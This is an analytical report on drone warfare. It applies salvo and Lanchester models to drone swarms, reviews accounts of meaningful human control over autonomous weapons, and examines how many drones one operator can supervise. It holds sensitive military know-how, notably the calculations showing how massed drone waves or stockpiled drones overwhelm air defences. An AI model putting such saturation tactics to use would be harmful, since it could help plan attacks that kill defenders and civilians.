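Hughes began with the aircraft carrier battles of 1942, in which each carrier sent out its aircraft in one large attack instead of wearing the enemy down with continuous gunfire. On average, one carrier's aircraft put one enemy carrier out of action. If three carriers fight two and both sides attack at the same time, the larger side disables both enemy carriers but loses two of its own. Under the square law, it would have lost the equivalent of only 0.76 of a carrier. The smaller side does better in an exchange of salvos because it delivers its full attack before it suffers any damage.

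By 1944, American fighters and anti-aircraft guns were stopping so many attackers that Hughes had to include defence in the calculation. The same form works for missiles. The number of targets that a wave puts out of action is

(accurate shots − shots the defence stops) ÷ hits needed to disable one target

The result cannot be less than zero or more than the number of targets. If both sides fire, each has its own version of the equation. Hughes assumes that the defence stops every accurate shot until it reaches its limit, and that every accurate shot after that hits. He also assumes that the attacker spreads its fire evenly, and that a damaged target loses fighting power in proportion to the hits it has taken.

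If five air defence sites can each stop eight drones per wave, together they can stop 40, so a wave of 40 does no damage. If each site fails after four hits, a wave of 50 gets ten drones through, enough to disable two and a half sites, and a wave of 60 gets 20 through, enough to disable all five. Increasing the wave from 40 to 60 drones therefore takes the attacker from no damage to complete success, a bigger gain than the square law gives. The drones have to arrive together, because two separate waves of 30 would achieve nothing.

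The first 40 drones fail only if they spread their attack evenly across the sites or if the sites can protect one another. Hughes points out that an attacker could do better by concentrating on some targets, although he doubts that anyone in a real battle would have enough information to find the best distribution.

The salvo model can seem to make a strong case for numbers. In *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, Hughes (1995) shows that if one fleet's ships have twice the striking power, defences and ability to survive hits of another's, the other fleet can match it with twice as many ships. Hughes concludes that numerical superiority is the most consistently useful advantage a fleet can have.

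This result does not transfer directly to one-way drones, because in the salvo model such a drone is a missile, not a ship. Doubling a navy's ships doubles its shots, its defences and the number of targets the enemy has to hit, while doubling an army's drones only doubles its shots. To get all the benefits of Hughes's larger fleet, the army would also need twice as many launch crews and launch sites.

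### Defences that stop a fixed share

Real air defences let some drones through even when few attack, because a radar misses one or an interceptor fails. They do not stop every drone up to a limit. If a defence instead stops a fixed share of any attack, there is no threshold. The table compares the five sites with a defence that always stops 80 percent of the drones.

| Drones in one wave | Hits if the defence can stop 40 | Hits if the defence stops 80 percent |
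|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 4 |
| 40 | 0 | 8 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 60 | 20 | 12 |
| 100 | 60 | 20 |

Against the defence that stops 80 percent of drones, an attacker needs 100 drones to score the 20 hits that would disable all five sites. It could send them together or in ten waves of ten with the same result, as long as the defence does not change. The number of hits grows in proportion to the number of drones, as it would under the linear law.

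In December 2026, Ukraine reported shooting down 80 percent of Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones, which are faster than the propeller-driven Shahed. *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026) quotes the country's commander-in-chief, who gave that figure as a minimum and called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation". In September, Ukraine stopped about 55 percent of the 2,730 jet drones Russia launched, so roughly 1,230 got through. At 80 percent, Russia would have to launch about 6,100 for the same number to get through.

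An average like this cannot show whether there is a threshold. Ukraine might stop four out of five drones every night, or it might stop nearly all of them on quiet nights and far fewer during large attacks. We would have to compare interception rates for attacks of different sizes to find out. *Iran's Drone Advantage* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) argues that large enough attacks can overwhelm even the best current defences. This is plausible, since a fighter can carry only a few missiles and a launcher has to reload.

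The most realistic defence probably has both weaknesses. Suppose it stops 80 percent of the drones until it has shot down 40, then runs out of interceptors. It reaches this limit at 50 drones, and every further drone gets through. In each row of the table, this defence allows the larger of the two numbers of hits. Extra drones therefore always help the attacker, and each adds five times as many hits on average once the interceptors run out.

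Quality can also change quickly, as it did in Ukraine. *Iran's Drone Advantage* put Ukraine's success against Shaheds at about 80 percent in March 2026. By December, Fenbert reports, Ukraine was stopping between 95 and 100 percent of the propeller-driven ones, depending on the weather. At 95 percent, an attacker needs four times as many drones as at 80 percent to score the same number of hits. Russia responded partly by using a better drone. It began launching jet drones in large numbers in late summer, which suggests that simply sending more propeller-driven ones was no longer enough.

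### When to concentrate

Davis, a US Army colonel with a background in special operations, argues that armies should usually spread their forces out, even if drones are most effective in large waves. An army still needs many troops to take or hold ground, he says, but a large group within range of enemy drones attracts more attacks than it can survive. For example, he calculates that one drone operator could attack an approaching tank six times before the tank came close enough to fire back.

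Davis therefore advises commanders to keep their troops dispersed until they have destroyed or suppressed the enemy's drones and sensors, then to concentrate quickly, take the objective and disperse again before the enemy recovers. An infantry company that stays together too long may win its attack and then lose everything to the drones that arrive next.

This advice is about soldiers and vehicles. It does not conflict with sending drones in large waves, because drones can take off from many separate places and arrive at the same time.

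Whether dispersion helps also depends on the defence. The five sites can together stop 40 drones if they are close enough to protect one another. If they are farther apart, each can stop only eight, and 12 drones are enough to disable one. Hughes accepts that strong defences can make concentration worthwhile for this reason. Dispersion makes more sense when it hides the targets or when their defences are too weak to be worth combining. These conditions fit infantry under attack by quadcopters fairly well, but they fit air defences around a city less well because the enemy already knows where those are.

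A force made of many small units may have an advantage that neither Lanchester's equations nor the salvo model captures. *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021) studies a game in which two sides divide their forces among several battlefields. The side with smaller units could exploit its opponent's need to commit strength in large blocks. This advantage shrank as the forces grew, because a side with enough large units can also divide its force fairly precisely. It persisted at any size when the battlefields required different capabilities. The result is therefore better evidence for having a variety of drones than for having as many as possible, though the RAND researchers call for more realistic versions of the game.

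### Interceptors and factories

Even a defence that stops every drone may be too expensive to keep up. Davis compares the SM-3, an American interceptor that costs more than $15 million, with the drones of the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that attacked ships in the Red Sea. He puts the price of their drones at $2,000 to $20,000, so one interceptor costs at least 750 times as much. The comparison is extreme, because the SM-3 is designed to hit ballistic missiles above the atmosphere and would not normally be used against a drone. But the same problem arose in September 2025, when Dutch F-35s fired Sidewinder air-to-air missiles at cheap Russian drones over Poland. *Iran's Drone Advantage* calls this catastrophic in terms of cost.

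When deciding whether to fire, however, a defender should compare the price of the interceptor with the damage the drone would do, not with the price of the drone. A $1 million missile is worth using against a $35,000 drone that would otherwise destroy a $10 million transformer. The ratio of the interceptor's price to the drone's matters more over a long war, when the attacker can keep buying drones and the defender runs short of money or missiles.

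Ukraine may run short of missiles before it runs short of money. Its F-16s account for 40 percent of the jet drones brought down, and Fenbert reports that both the F-16s and Ukraine's MiG fighters are short of air-to-air missiles. If the F-16s ran out of missiles and no other defense made up for them, an interception rate of 80 percent would fall to about 48 percent. More than two and a half times as many drones would then get through, even if Russia launched the same number.

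Cheaper interceptors could change this. Davis describes Ukrainian drones that ram or shoot at other drones and cost a fraction as much as a missile. With these, the defender can also benefit from large numbers of cheap weapons. If interceptors become as cheap and plentiful as the drones they stop, the attacker loses much of its cost advantage, although it can still choose where to attack while the defender has to protect many places.

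In a long drone war, production plays the role of the term P in Engel's equations, because an army cannot keep launching more one-way drones than it receives. Davis reports that each month one Ukrainian company makes more than 30,000 drones, while the whole United States makes 50,000 standard 155-millimetre artillery rounds. He expects drone production to keep growing, because cheaper parts encourage people to find new uses for drones, which increases demand and lowers costs further.

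How an army should use this supply depends on the defence. Suppose it receives 20 drones a day and faces the five sites that can stop 40. It will never score a hit if it launches all 20 every day, but if it saves them for three days, it can send 60 and disable every site. Against a defence that always stops 80 percent, the army gains nothing by waiting. A steady stream of drones can also use up the defender's interceptors faster than factories replace them, which lowers the number of drones the attacker needs for its next large wave.

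### How far "numbers win" survives

The records give little reason to think that doubling the number of drones makes a force four times as strong. They much better support the weaker claim that hits rise roughly in proportion to the number of drones launched, if the targets, tactics and defences stay the same. Once the defence runs out of interceptors, the gain can be far greater. But a better defence can cancel a large increase in numbers within months, as Ukraine's did with ordinary Shaheds.

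This matters for human control because the number of pilots an attacker needs depends on the kind of defence. Against a defence that stops a fixed share of drones, ten pilots who each fly ten drones in succession can do as much damage as 100 pilots who each fly one. Against a defence with a threshold, all 100 drones may have to arrive at once, and ten pilots would then be too few unless most of the drones could reach their targets without a pilot.

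## What does meaningful human control require?

A drone that reaches its target without a pilot may still be under human control, because a person decided where to send it and what it could attack. Armed forces, lawyers and campaigners mostly agree that people should keep some control of this kind. They disagree about how much of an attack a person must decide, and how late that person must be able to change it.

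### Where the phrase came from

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a criticism of British policy by Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons. The British government had just promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Two years earlier, its Ministry of Defence had described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this would be legal if the system properly applied the laws of war. Article 36 replied that people would always set some limits on a weapon's mission, so a bare promise of human control ruled out very little.

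The group made three demands. First, the people who plan and carry out an attack must have information about the target area, why each object was selected as a target, the aim of the mission, and the likely immediate and later effects. Second, a person must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, the people who plan and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens. In a later briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control must involve more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

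These requirements apply to each *individual attack*. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several targets, but thought control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. It did not explain how to count attacks, which matters a great deal when one order launches hundreds of drones.

Other people soon spoke of meaningful human control without specifying individual attacks. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, pointed out that the control could be over weapon systems, over functions such as selecting targets, or over individual attacks. A navy can have excellent control over a missile system, by testing the missiles and training the crews, without anyone choosing what each missile hits.

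### Other accounts of control

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, began with weapons that armed forces already use. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have seconds to decide, knows about the target only through sensors and computers, and relies on another computer to guide the missile. Horowitz and Scharre think a usable definition has to count this as control. They propose three conditions:

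1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Designers have tested the weapon, and operators have had the training, to make control effective.

A commander could meet all three before launch, so these conditions are easier for an autonomous weapon to satisfy than Article 36's.

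Horowitz and Scharre also ask what "meaningful human control" adds to existing law. Some people think it only describes how to design and use weapons to comply with the laws of war. Others want a new rule that would make weapons without such control illegal, even if they complied with every existing rule. Supporters of a new rule worry that nobody would be held accountable for a malfunction. They also think a person should weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, even if a machine could reach the same answer, because this is a moral judgment. And a weapon that is lawful when it works might attack a great many wrong targets when it fails.

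The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different account in 2018, with two conditions, called *tracking* and *tracing*. Tracking means that the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, a commander who wants to stop an armoured attack would not want to kill a surrendering crew, so the weapon has to respond to signs of surrender. Tracing means that at least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it. On this account, an operator with a stop button may have little control if the weapon cannot detect the things the operator cares about. However, designers, commanders and operators may have different reasons, and no standard test can show whose reasons a drone is tracking.

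In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended limits that are easier to check. States would restrict autonomous weapons to certain types of target, such as objects that are military by nature, and limit the area, duration and scale of their use. They would use the weapons only where no civilians are present, and under human supervisors who can step in and switch them off. The committee also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand or predict.

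Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studied how air forces choose their targets, argued in 2019 against looking for control only at the moment of firing. By the time a pilot takes off, other people have set the objective, studied the target, chosen a weapon and estimated the harm to civilians. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may not see the target and may have little to add to those decisions. The air force as a whole can therefore have more control than the pilot.

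Ekelhof's point makes it easier to accept a weapon that nobody supervises in flight, but it also means a person at the last step may be unable to correct earlier mistakes. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* recounts that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran early in the 2026 war, reportedly because old data still labelled it a military facility. A pilot assigned those coordinates would have had no reason to object.

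### The American standard

The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense policy that also defines an autonomous weapon. The directive requires developers to test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls.

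Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects are exempt if an operator supervises them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, including those that target people, and does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for keeping this ambiguity when it revised the 2012 text. Britain's test of "context-appropriate human involvement" is no more precise, and UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* criticises its lack of detail. Outsiders also cannot see how the Pentagon applies its standard. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*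 (2023), officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review.

Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive has never required a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. Horowitz, whose office at the Pentagon wrote the 2023 version, says it left the phrase out on purpose. In his view, people exercise the necessary judgment when a commander authorises force and an operator launches the weapon. One of his examples is the Phalanx, a gun that has protected American warships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly but can switch it to automatic when more missiles are coming than a person can track. Another is a future air-to-air missile that would search for its target with computer vision and that nobody could overrule after launch. Horowitz would stop using the language of loops because it suggests continuous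 supervision, which even ordinary guided missiles do not have. He says the government opposes the phrase "meaningful human control" for the same reason.

Horowitz is right about the directive's text, but the misunderstanding persists inside the Pentagon. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive is still somewhat stricter than Horowitz's missile example suggests. It incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", so a missile that nobody can overrule would presumably have to detect its own errors and break off the attack by itself.

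The Pentagon did not revise the directive in 2025. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster, but it also calls for systems that are "controllable", meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. A week later, the Democratic senator Gallego (2026) warned the defense secretary that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The update was due by 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one by early December, so the January 2023 version is still the latest public text.

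Congress might define the standard itself. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's bill that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and records of how it selected its targets. The bill would come closer to what Article 36 wants than anything in the directive, but Liang considers its passage uncertain.

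### Four tests

We can draw four tests from these accounts, whichever phrase one prefers:

1. Do the people who authorise the attack know enough about the targets, the area and the civilians in it?
2. Does someone have a real chance to refuse the attack or to stop it?
3. Will the weapon behave as those people expect?
4. Is there a person who can fairly answer for the result?

The tests depend on one another. A chance to stop an attack matters less if the weapon is highly predictable and the situation cannot change before the strike, and more as the commander's information gets older. Answerability also depends on the other three tests, because it is hard to blame someone for a mistake they could neither foresee nor prevent.

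### A person approves each strike

A quadcopter pilot who recognises a vehicle as a tank and chooses to hit it can pass all four tests. The pilot sees the target until the end, can turn the drone away, knows roughly what it will do and can be asked to explain the decision.

A decision can pass the tests and still be wrong. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009, when Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers. Twenty hours in, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and the platoon's snipers and machine-gun team reported movement. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. He thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped, but he opposes letting it make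 the decision.

Approval can also be a formality. A person who gets two seconds and a coloured box on a screen learns little about the target and has no real chance to refuse. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* also argues that mandatory human control can overload people already under stress and so cause accidents. The overload gets worse as the number of drones grows, because human attention is limited, and people who approve targets that AI proposes may defer to it. The first case therefore passes only if the person has enough time and information to refuse.

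### One order releases 500 drones against armoured vehicles

Suppose instead that a commander orders 500 drones to attack armoured vehicles inside a marked area of open country for one hour, and nobody approves the individual strikes.

American policy would treat the same drones and software differently depending on how the commander words this order. The Department of Defense counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a particular model of tank. If reconnaissance has found one tank battalion and the drones will attack only that battalion, the weapon may be semi-autonomous and need no senior review. If the drones are allowed to attack any tank in the area, the weapon is autonomous and needs senior review.

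The commander can pass the test of knowledge if recent reconnaissance shows that the area contains an armoured force and few civilians. But this could change within an hour if refugees drive in or a crew abandons its tank and surrenders. A ten-minute limit would leave less time for such changes, and a smaller area would be easier to check beforehand.

How predictable the drones are depends on their software's error rate and on what else is in the area. Suppose there are 100 armoured vehicles and 1,000 others, such as trucks and tractors. If the software recognises 95 percent of the armoured vehicles and mistakes 1 percent of the others for armour, scanning every vehicle once produces 95 correct matches and ten false ones.

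With 500 drones, the software may check each of the other vehicles many more times, because the surplus drones keep searching once the real targets are gone. If it checks each vehicle ten times, and each check carries an independent 1 percent chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match per vehicle is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. About 96 vehicles would then be misidentified instead of ten. In practice the checks would not be independent, because the same software tends to classify the same vehicle the same way, so the number would probably fall between ten and 96. Sending more drones than there are targets can therefore make the result worse for bystanders, even when each drone is as accurate as before.

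Drones that share software can also fail together. Five hundred copies of one program might all mistake the same model of tractor for a tank, which 500 human pilots would not do. Testing can find some of these errors in advance, but the results are less reassuring when the drones are used somewhere unlike the test range. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) identifies poor reliability in unfamiliar environments as one of the main risks of AI-powered weapons.

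The commander can refuse to order the attack, but stopping it after that requires a working radio link and some way to learn that it is going wrong. If 500 drones strike at an even rate over an hour and someone notices a mistake after ten minutes, about 83 have already attacked and the commander can still recall 417. If they all arrive within five minutes, none are left to recall. Control therefore conflicts with military advantage, because the salvo model suggests that arriving together is the best way to overwhelm an air defence that can stop only a fixed number of drones at once. Releasing the drones in groups of 50 and checking the results each time would give the commander ten decisions instead of one, but all ten groups might fail against such a defence.

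The commander is clearly answerable for choosing the area, time and type of target. It is much less clear who should answer for it if the drones then attack a column of tractors because of a flaw that no test revealed.

This order can meet Horowitz and Scharre's conditions if the software has done well in similar terrain and the area is nearly free of civilians. It probably does not meet Article 36's conditions, because several hundred strikes over an hour look more like many attacks than one. It includes all of the Red Cross's limits on target, area and duration, but would still fall short of the Red Cross's recommendations if the commander could not intervene.

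### The same order over a city, with people as targets

Now suppose that the commander gives the same order for a city and tells the drones to attack enemy fighters. If there are 1,000 fighters among 100,000 other people, software with the same error rates does far worse:

| | Armoured vehicles, open country | Fighters, city |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 100 | 1,000 |
| Other vehicles or people | 1,000 | 100,000 |
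| Real targets matched | 95 | 950 |
| Others matched by mistake | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share of matches that are mistakes | 10 percent | 51 percent |

If the 500 drones attacked a random selection of these matches, about 256 would attack civilians. The software is as accurate as before, but civilians now outnumber targets by 100 to one instead of ten to one.

Real software would probably also make more errors in the city. A tank has a distinctive shape, but whether someone is a fighter can depend on what that person is doing and why. Ramos describes a figure in an upstairs window who might be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot, and a child crouching by the road who might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. The law also protects wounded and surrendering fighters, so a correct match can become a wrong one within seconds.

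This order fails the test of knowledge, because no commander can know who will be in the streets of a city over the next hour. It fails the test of predictability for the same reason. A stop button would help only after the first civilians had died, and only if someone noticed. The commander would be easier to hold responsible than in open country because the harm was foreseeable, but foreseeable harm is a reason not to give the order.

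People who disagree about much else come close to agreeing that autonomous weapons are less suited to attacking people, especially among civilians. The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that target people. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close combat among civilians. Horowitz expects them to work best on "cleaner" battlefields. He finds it much easier to imagine proving that software can identify ships and aircraft than proving that it can judge whether a person is a combatant. Even the British doctrine that provoked Article 36 in 2013 described autonomy that worked in uncluttered surroundings as unlikely to be much help in cities.

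### Is control at launch enough?

The disagreement therefore matters most in the open-country case. Horowitz's best argument for accepting control at launch is that armed forces already rely on it. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and a pilot often cannot recall a missile. We judge the people who fire these weapons by what they knew and decided before firing. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz adds that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s. A rule requiring supervision until impact would rule out many existing weapons or require a radio link that the enemy can jam.

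Opponents of autonomous weapons can also overestimate the people they want to keep in charge. Heller (2023) argues that they compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, when real soldiers are often frightened, tired or angry. A tested program might make fewer mistakes than real soldiers do, at least when the targets are tanks.

The best argument on the other side is that a commander who launches searching drones decides less than a gunner who fires a shell. The gunner chooses where the shell will land, while the commander of the 500 drones chooses a category of target and an area. The software later chooses which objects to destroy, using facts the commander has never seen. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) treats a weapon that selects and engages targets without meaningful human control as a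 new kind of weapon, because humans have historically dictated how weapons are used. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the American advocacy group ARI, similarly asks Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill, partly to keep the armed forces effective.

The law gives some support to those who want human control to continue after launch. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. A commander who cannot see the drones' targets will not find this out. Defenders of control at launch can answer that the same is true of long-range missiles, and that the rule applies only to what people can know. But under that reading, an army could avoid the duty by keeping its commanders uninformed.

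Horowitz's comparison with existing weapons is convincing when little can change between the decision and the strike. A shell lands within a minute or two, and an air-to-air missile searches a patch of sky that usually contains few civilians. The comparison is weaker for a drone that searches for an hour over ground where people live. Control at launch could be enough for the 500 drones if the area is nearly empty of civilians, the search lasts minutes and the software has proved reliable in that terrain. If the commander cannot meet those conditions, someone needs to be able to see what the drones are about to attack and stop them.

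## Why do large numbers of drones strain human control?

Lanchester's equations have no term for pilots or software, so in the earlier example 950 cheap drones beat 300 better aircraft whether 950 people fly them or nobody does. Large numbers are an argument for autonomy only when an armed force cannot find enough people to direct all its drones at once. The argument depends on how many drones one person can direct, and on what "directing" a drone involves.

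### The square law with too few operators

Suppose that the people on the side with the cheap drones can direct only E drones at a time. The rest wait in reserve, and one joins the fight whenever the enemy destroys an active drone. The calculation below is this report's own illustration. It keeps the assumptions of the square law, except that drones in reserve neither fire nor are fired at.

As long as the cheap side has more than E drones left, exactly E of them are fighting. The better side then loses aircraft at a constant rate, while the cheap side's losses still depend on M:

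dM/dt = −aE

dN/dt = −bM

Dividing the second equation by the first gives dN/dM = qM/E, and integrating gives

N − qM²/(2E) = constant

This continues until the cheap side is down to its last E drones. From then on all of them can fight, so the ordinary square law applies. If m better aircraft are left at that moment, the two sides are evenly matched when E² = qm². The constant is then E − E²/(2E), or E/2. It must have the same value at the start of the battle, so the number of drones needed for an even match is

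N = E/2 + qM²/(2E)

The formula holds for E up to √q·M. Above that, the limit on operators makes no difference, because √q·M drones are enough under the ordinary square law. For 300 better aircraft and a quality ratio of nine, the results are:

| Drones that people can direct at once | Drones needed in total |
|---|---|
| 50 | 8,125 |
| 100 | 4,100 |
| 200 | 2,125 |
| 500 | 1,060 |
| 900 or more | 900 |

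The cheap side needs far more drones when each person can direct only a few. If 25 people can each direct four drones, E is 100 and the cheap side needs 4,100. If better software lets each person direct 20, E is 500 and the cheap side needs 1,060. Doing without people altogether would save only another 160 drones, so in this example the better software achieves 95 percent of the possible reduction.

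The table probably exaggerates how many extra drones the cheap side needs under a tight limit. When E is 100, it assumes that 300 aircraft can all fire usefully at 100 drones. If only one aircraft at a time can attack each drone, the cheap side needs 2,300 drones instead of 4,100, which is still more than twice as many as with no limit.

Removing the operators could also make each drone less effective. If it halves their effectiveness, the quality ratio doubles to 18 and the cheap side needs 1,273 drones. The same number of piloted drones could do as well if people could direct 373 of them at once.

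Extra drones cannot always make up for a shortage of operators. In the salvo example, the five air defence sites can together stop 40 drones per wave, so an attacker with only 40 pilots, each flying one drone, could send many waves without hitting anything.

### Five hundred decisions in ten minutes

Deciding what a drone should attack takes much less time than flying it there. Suppose 500 drones fly themselves and find 500 targets over ten minutes, and a person spends 30 seconds examining each target before approving or refusing it. That is a little over four hours of work, so finishing it in ten minutes would take 25 people working without pause.

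Twenty-five people is few compared with the 500 pilots needed to fly 500 quadcopters at the same time, but it is a minimum because it assumes that targets appear at a steady rate and that nobody rests. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Keeping everyone below that level would take 36 people. If half the targets appeared within the same two minutes, it would take 63 people to keep up, even without rest.

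A commander who is short of people could also have them spend less time examining each target. At two seconds per target, two people could approve all 500, but their approval would be a formality, and human control would be weaker even though the rules hadn't changed.

Replacing approval with a veto does not solve the problem. If each drone reported its target and then waited 30 seconds for an objection, an average of 25 reports would be open at any moment, and a single supervisor could spend 1.2 seconds on each. When people fall behind under a veto, the drones attack targets that nobody has examined, whereas under a system of approval the drones wait and some targets escape.

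### How many drones can one person handle?

In the early 2000s the American computer scientist Dan Olsen and his colleagues proposed a measure called *fan-out*, the number of robots that one person can handle effectively. The formula is

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can control, and it depends on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to restore acceptable performance. A quadcopter pilot cannot look away at all, so the neglect time is zero and the fan-out is one. If each drone searches by itself for ten minutes and then needs a 30-second decision, the fan-out is 21.

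If the same drone finds a target every two minutes, its fan-out drops to five. Twenty-five people could then direct 125 drones instead of 525, and in the Lanchester example the cheap side would need about 3,300 drones instead of 1,030. Each operator can therefore direct fewer drones when there are many targets, which may be when a commander most wants to use large numbers of them.

Cummings and Mitchell argued that the formula is too optimistic because it leaves out waiting. Two drones may need help at once, in which case one has to queue. The operator may also fail to notice that a drone needs help. They added both delays to the interaction time:

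fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

They tested this with 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Participants had to replan routes when circumstances changed, which took an average of 81.5 seconds from selecting a drone to giving it a solution. Including the delays reduced the predicted fan-out by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much the software helped. If the same reductions applied to a fan-out of 21, the 500 drones would need roughly 40 to 70 people instead of 24.

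Most of the waiting came from problems that operators had not noticed. This persisted even with the most automated version of the software, which armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Predicted capacity still fell by 36 percent with that version. Another version warned of busy periods and recommended schedule changes, but participants focused so much on improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, and the experiment is better evidence that delays matter than of their size.

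Researchers have often looked for a fixed limit on how many craft one person can control. An older review for American defence intelligence, *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft*, put the limit at 16 if the operator only chooses destinations, seven for moderately complex tasks, and four for complex craft of different kinds. These limits apply to an operator who tracks each craft individually. Someone who gives orders to whole groups may be able to direct many more.

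### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested this with real robots in its OFFSET programme. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied the programme's final exercise, held at a US Army urban training site in November 2021. Two commanders, usually taking turns, directed small drones and ground vehicles through a virtual reality headset. On one day the team had 91 real vehicles ready, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated.

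The commander started a plan that the team had prepared, then ordered groups of vehicles to do further tasks, such as surveying a building. Software usually chose the vehicles for each task, and the vehicles found their own routes. Drones with low batteries could call for replacements. In the Oregon State University interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares these orders to the plays that an American football quarterback selects and adjusts to the situation. She says that one person could not have driven so many vehicles individually.

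The researchers estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from measurements such as heart rate, breathing and speech. Of 12,181 estimates, 377 (3.1 percent) were above the threshold for overload, which amounts to about half an hour in 17 hours. The share rose to 16.2 percent during 35 minutes in which the commander tried to keep as many vehicles as possible moving for an audience of visitors. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm, because the overload was brief and the commanders completed their missions.

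Factors other than the number of vehicles sometimes strained the commanders. The longest overload, four minutes and 15 seconds, came while the team was dealing with a failing radio network and had switched to 30 simulated vehicles. Workload also tended to rise when a commander had to pick vehicles individually, and one commander described feeling "red lined" when doing this continually. Once, a commander had to launch only the simulated drones from a list that also included real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew.

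Approving targets is closer to that task than to sending a group to survey a building, because a mistake in any one decision can kill someone. Approving 500 targets in ten minutes would also require 50 decisions a minute, whereas the busiest minute that Adams and colleagues describe included 14 orders, which they call a very high number.

OFFSET also left out the hardest part of targeting, which is judging whether a person is a fighter. Printed tags stood in for enemies, civilians and explosives, and a vehicle that read a tag could look up what it represented. The exercise therefore measured how hard the commanders worked, not whether they would have chosen the right targets. Both commanders had also helped develop the system and used it every week, so soldiers with ordinary training might do worse.

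The ratio of one person to a hundred vehicles excludes the other people who kept the swarm working, such as those who changed batteries and watched for accidents. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided the work into five roles. One person turned the mission plan into orders for the swarm, while an engineer monitored the network and each robot's condition. An army that automates flying may therefore need more technicians even if it needs fewer pilots.

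### Later studies

*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) tested pilots from Wing, a drone delivery company. Each pilot supervised simulated deliveries for an hour with a target of 25 to 30 drones in the air, and for another hour with a target of 80 to 100. The pilots also had to deal with approaching aircraft and bad weather. Their overall workload did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

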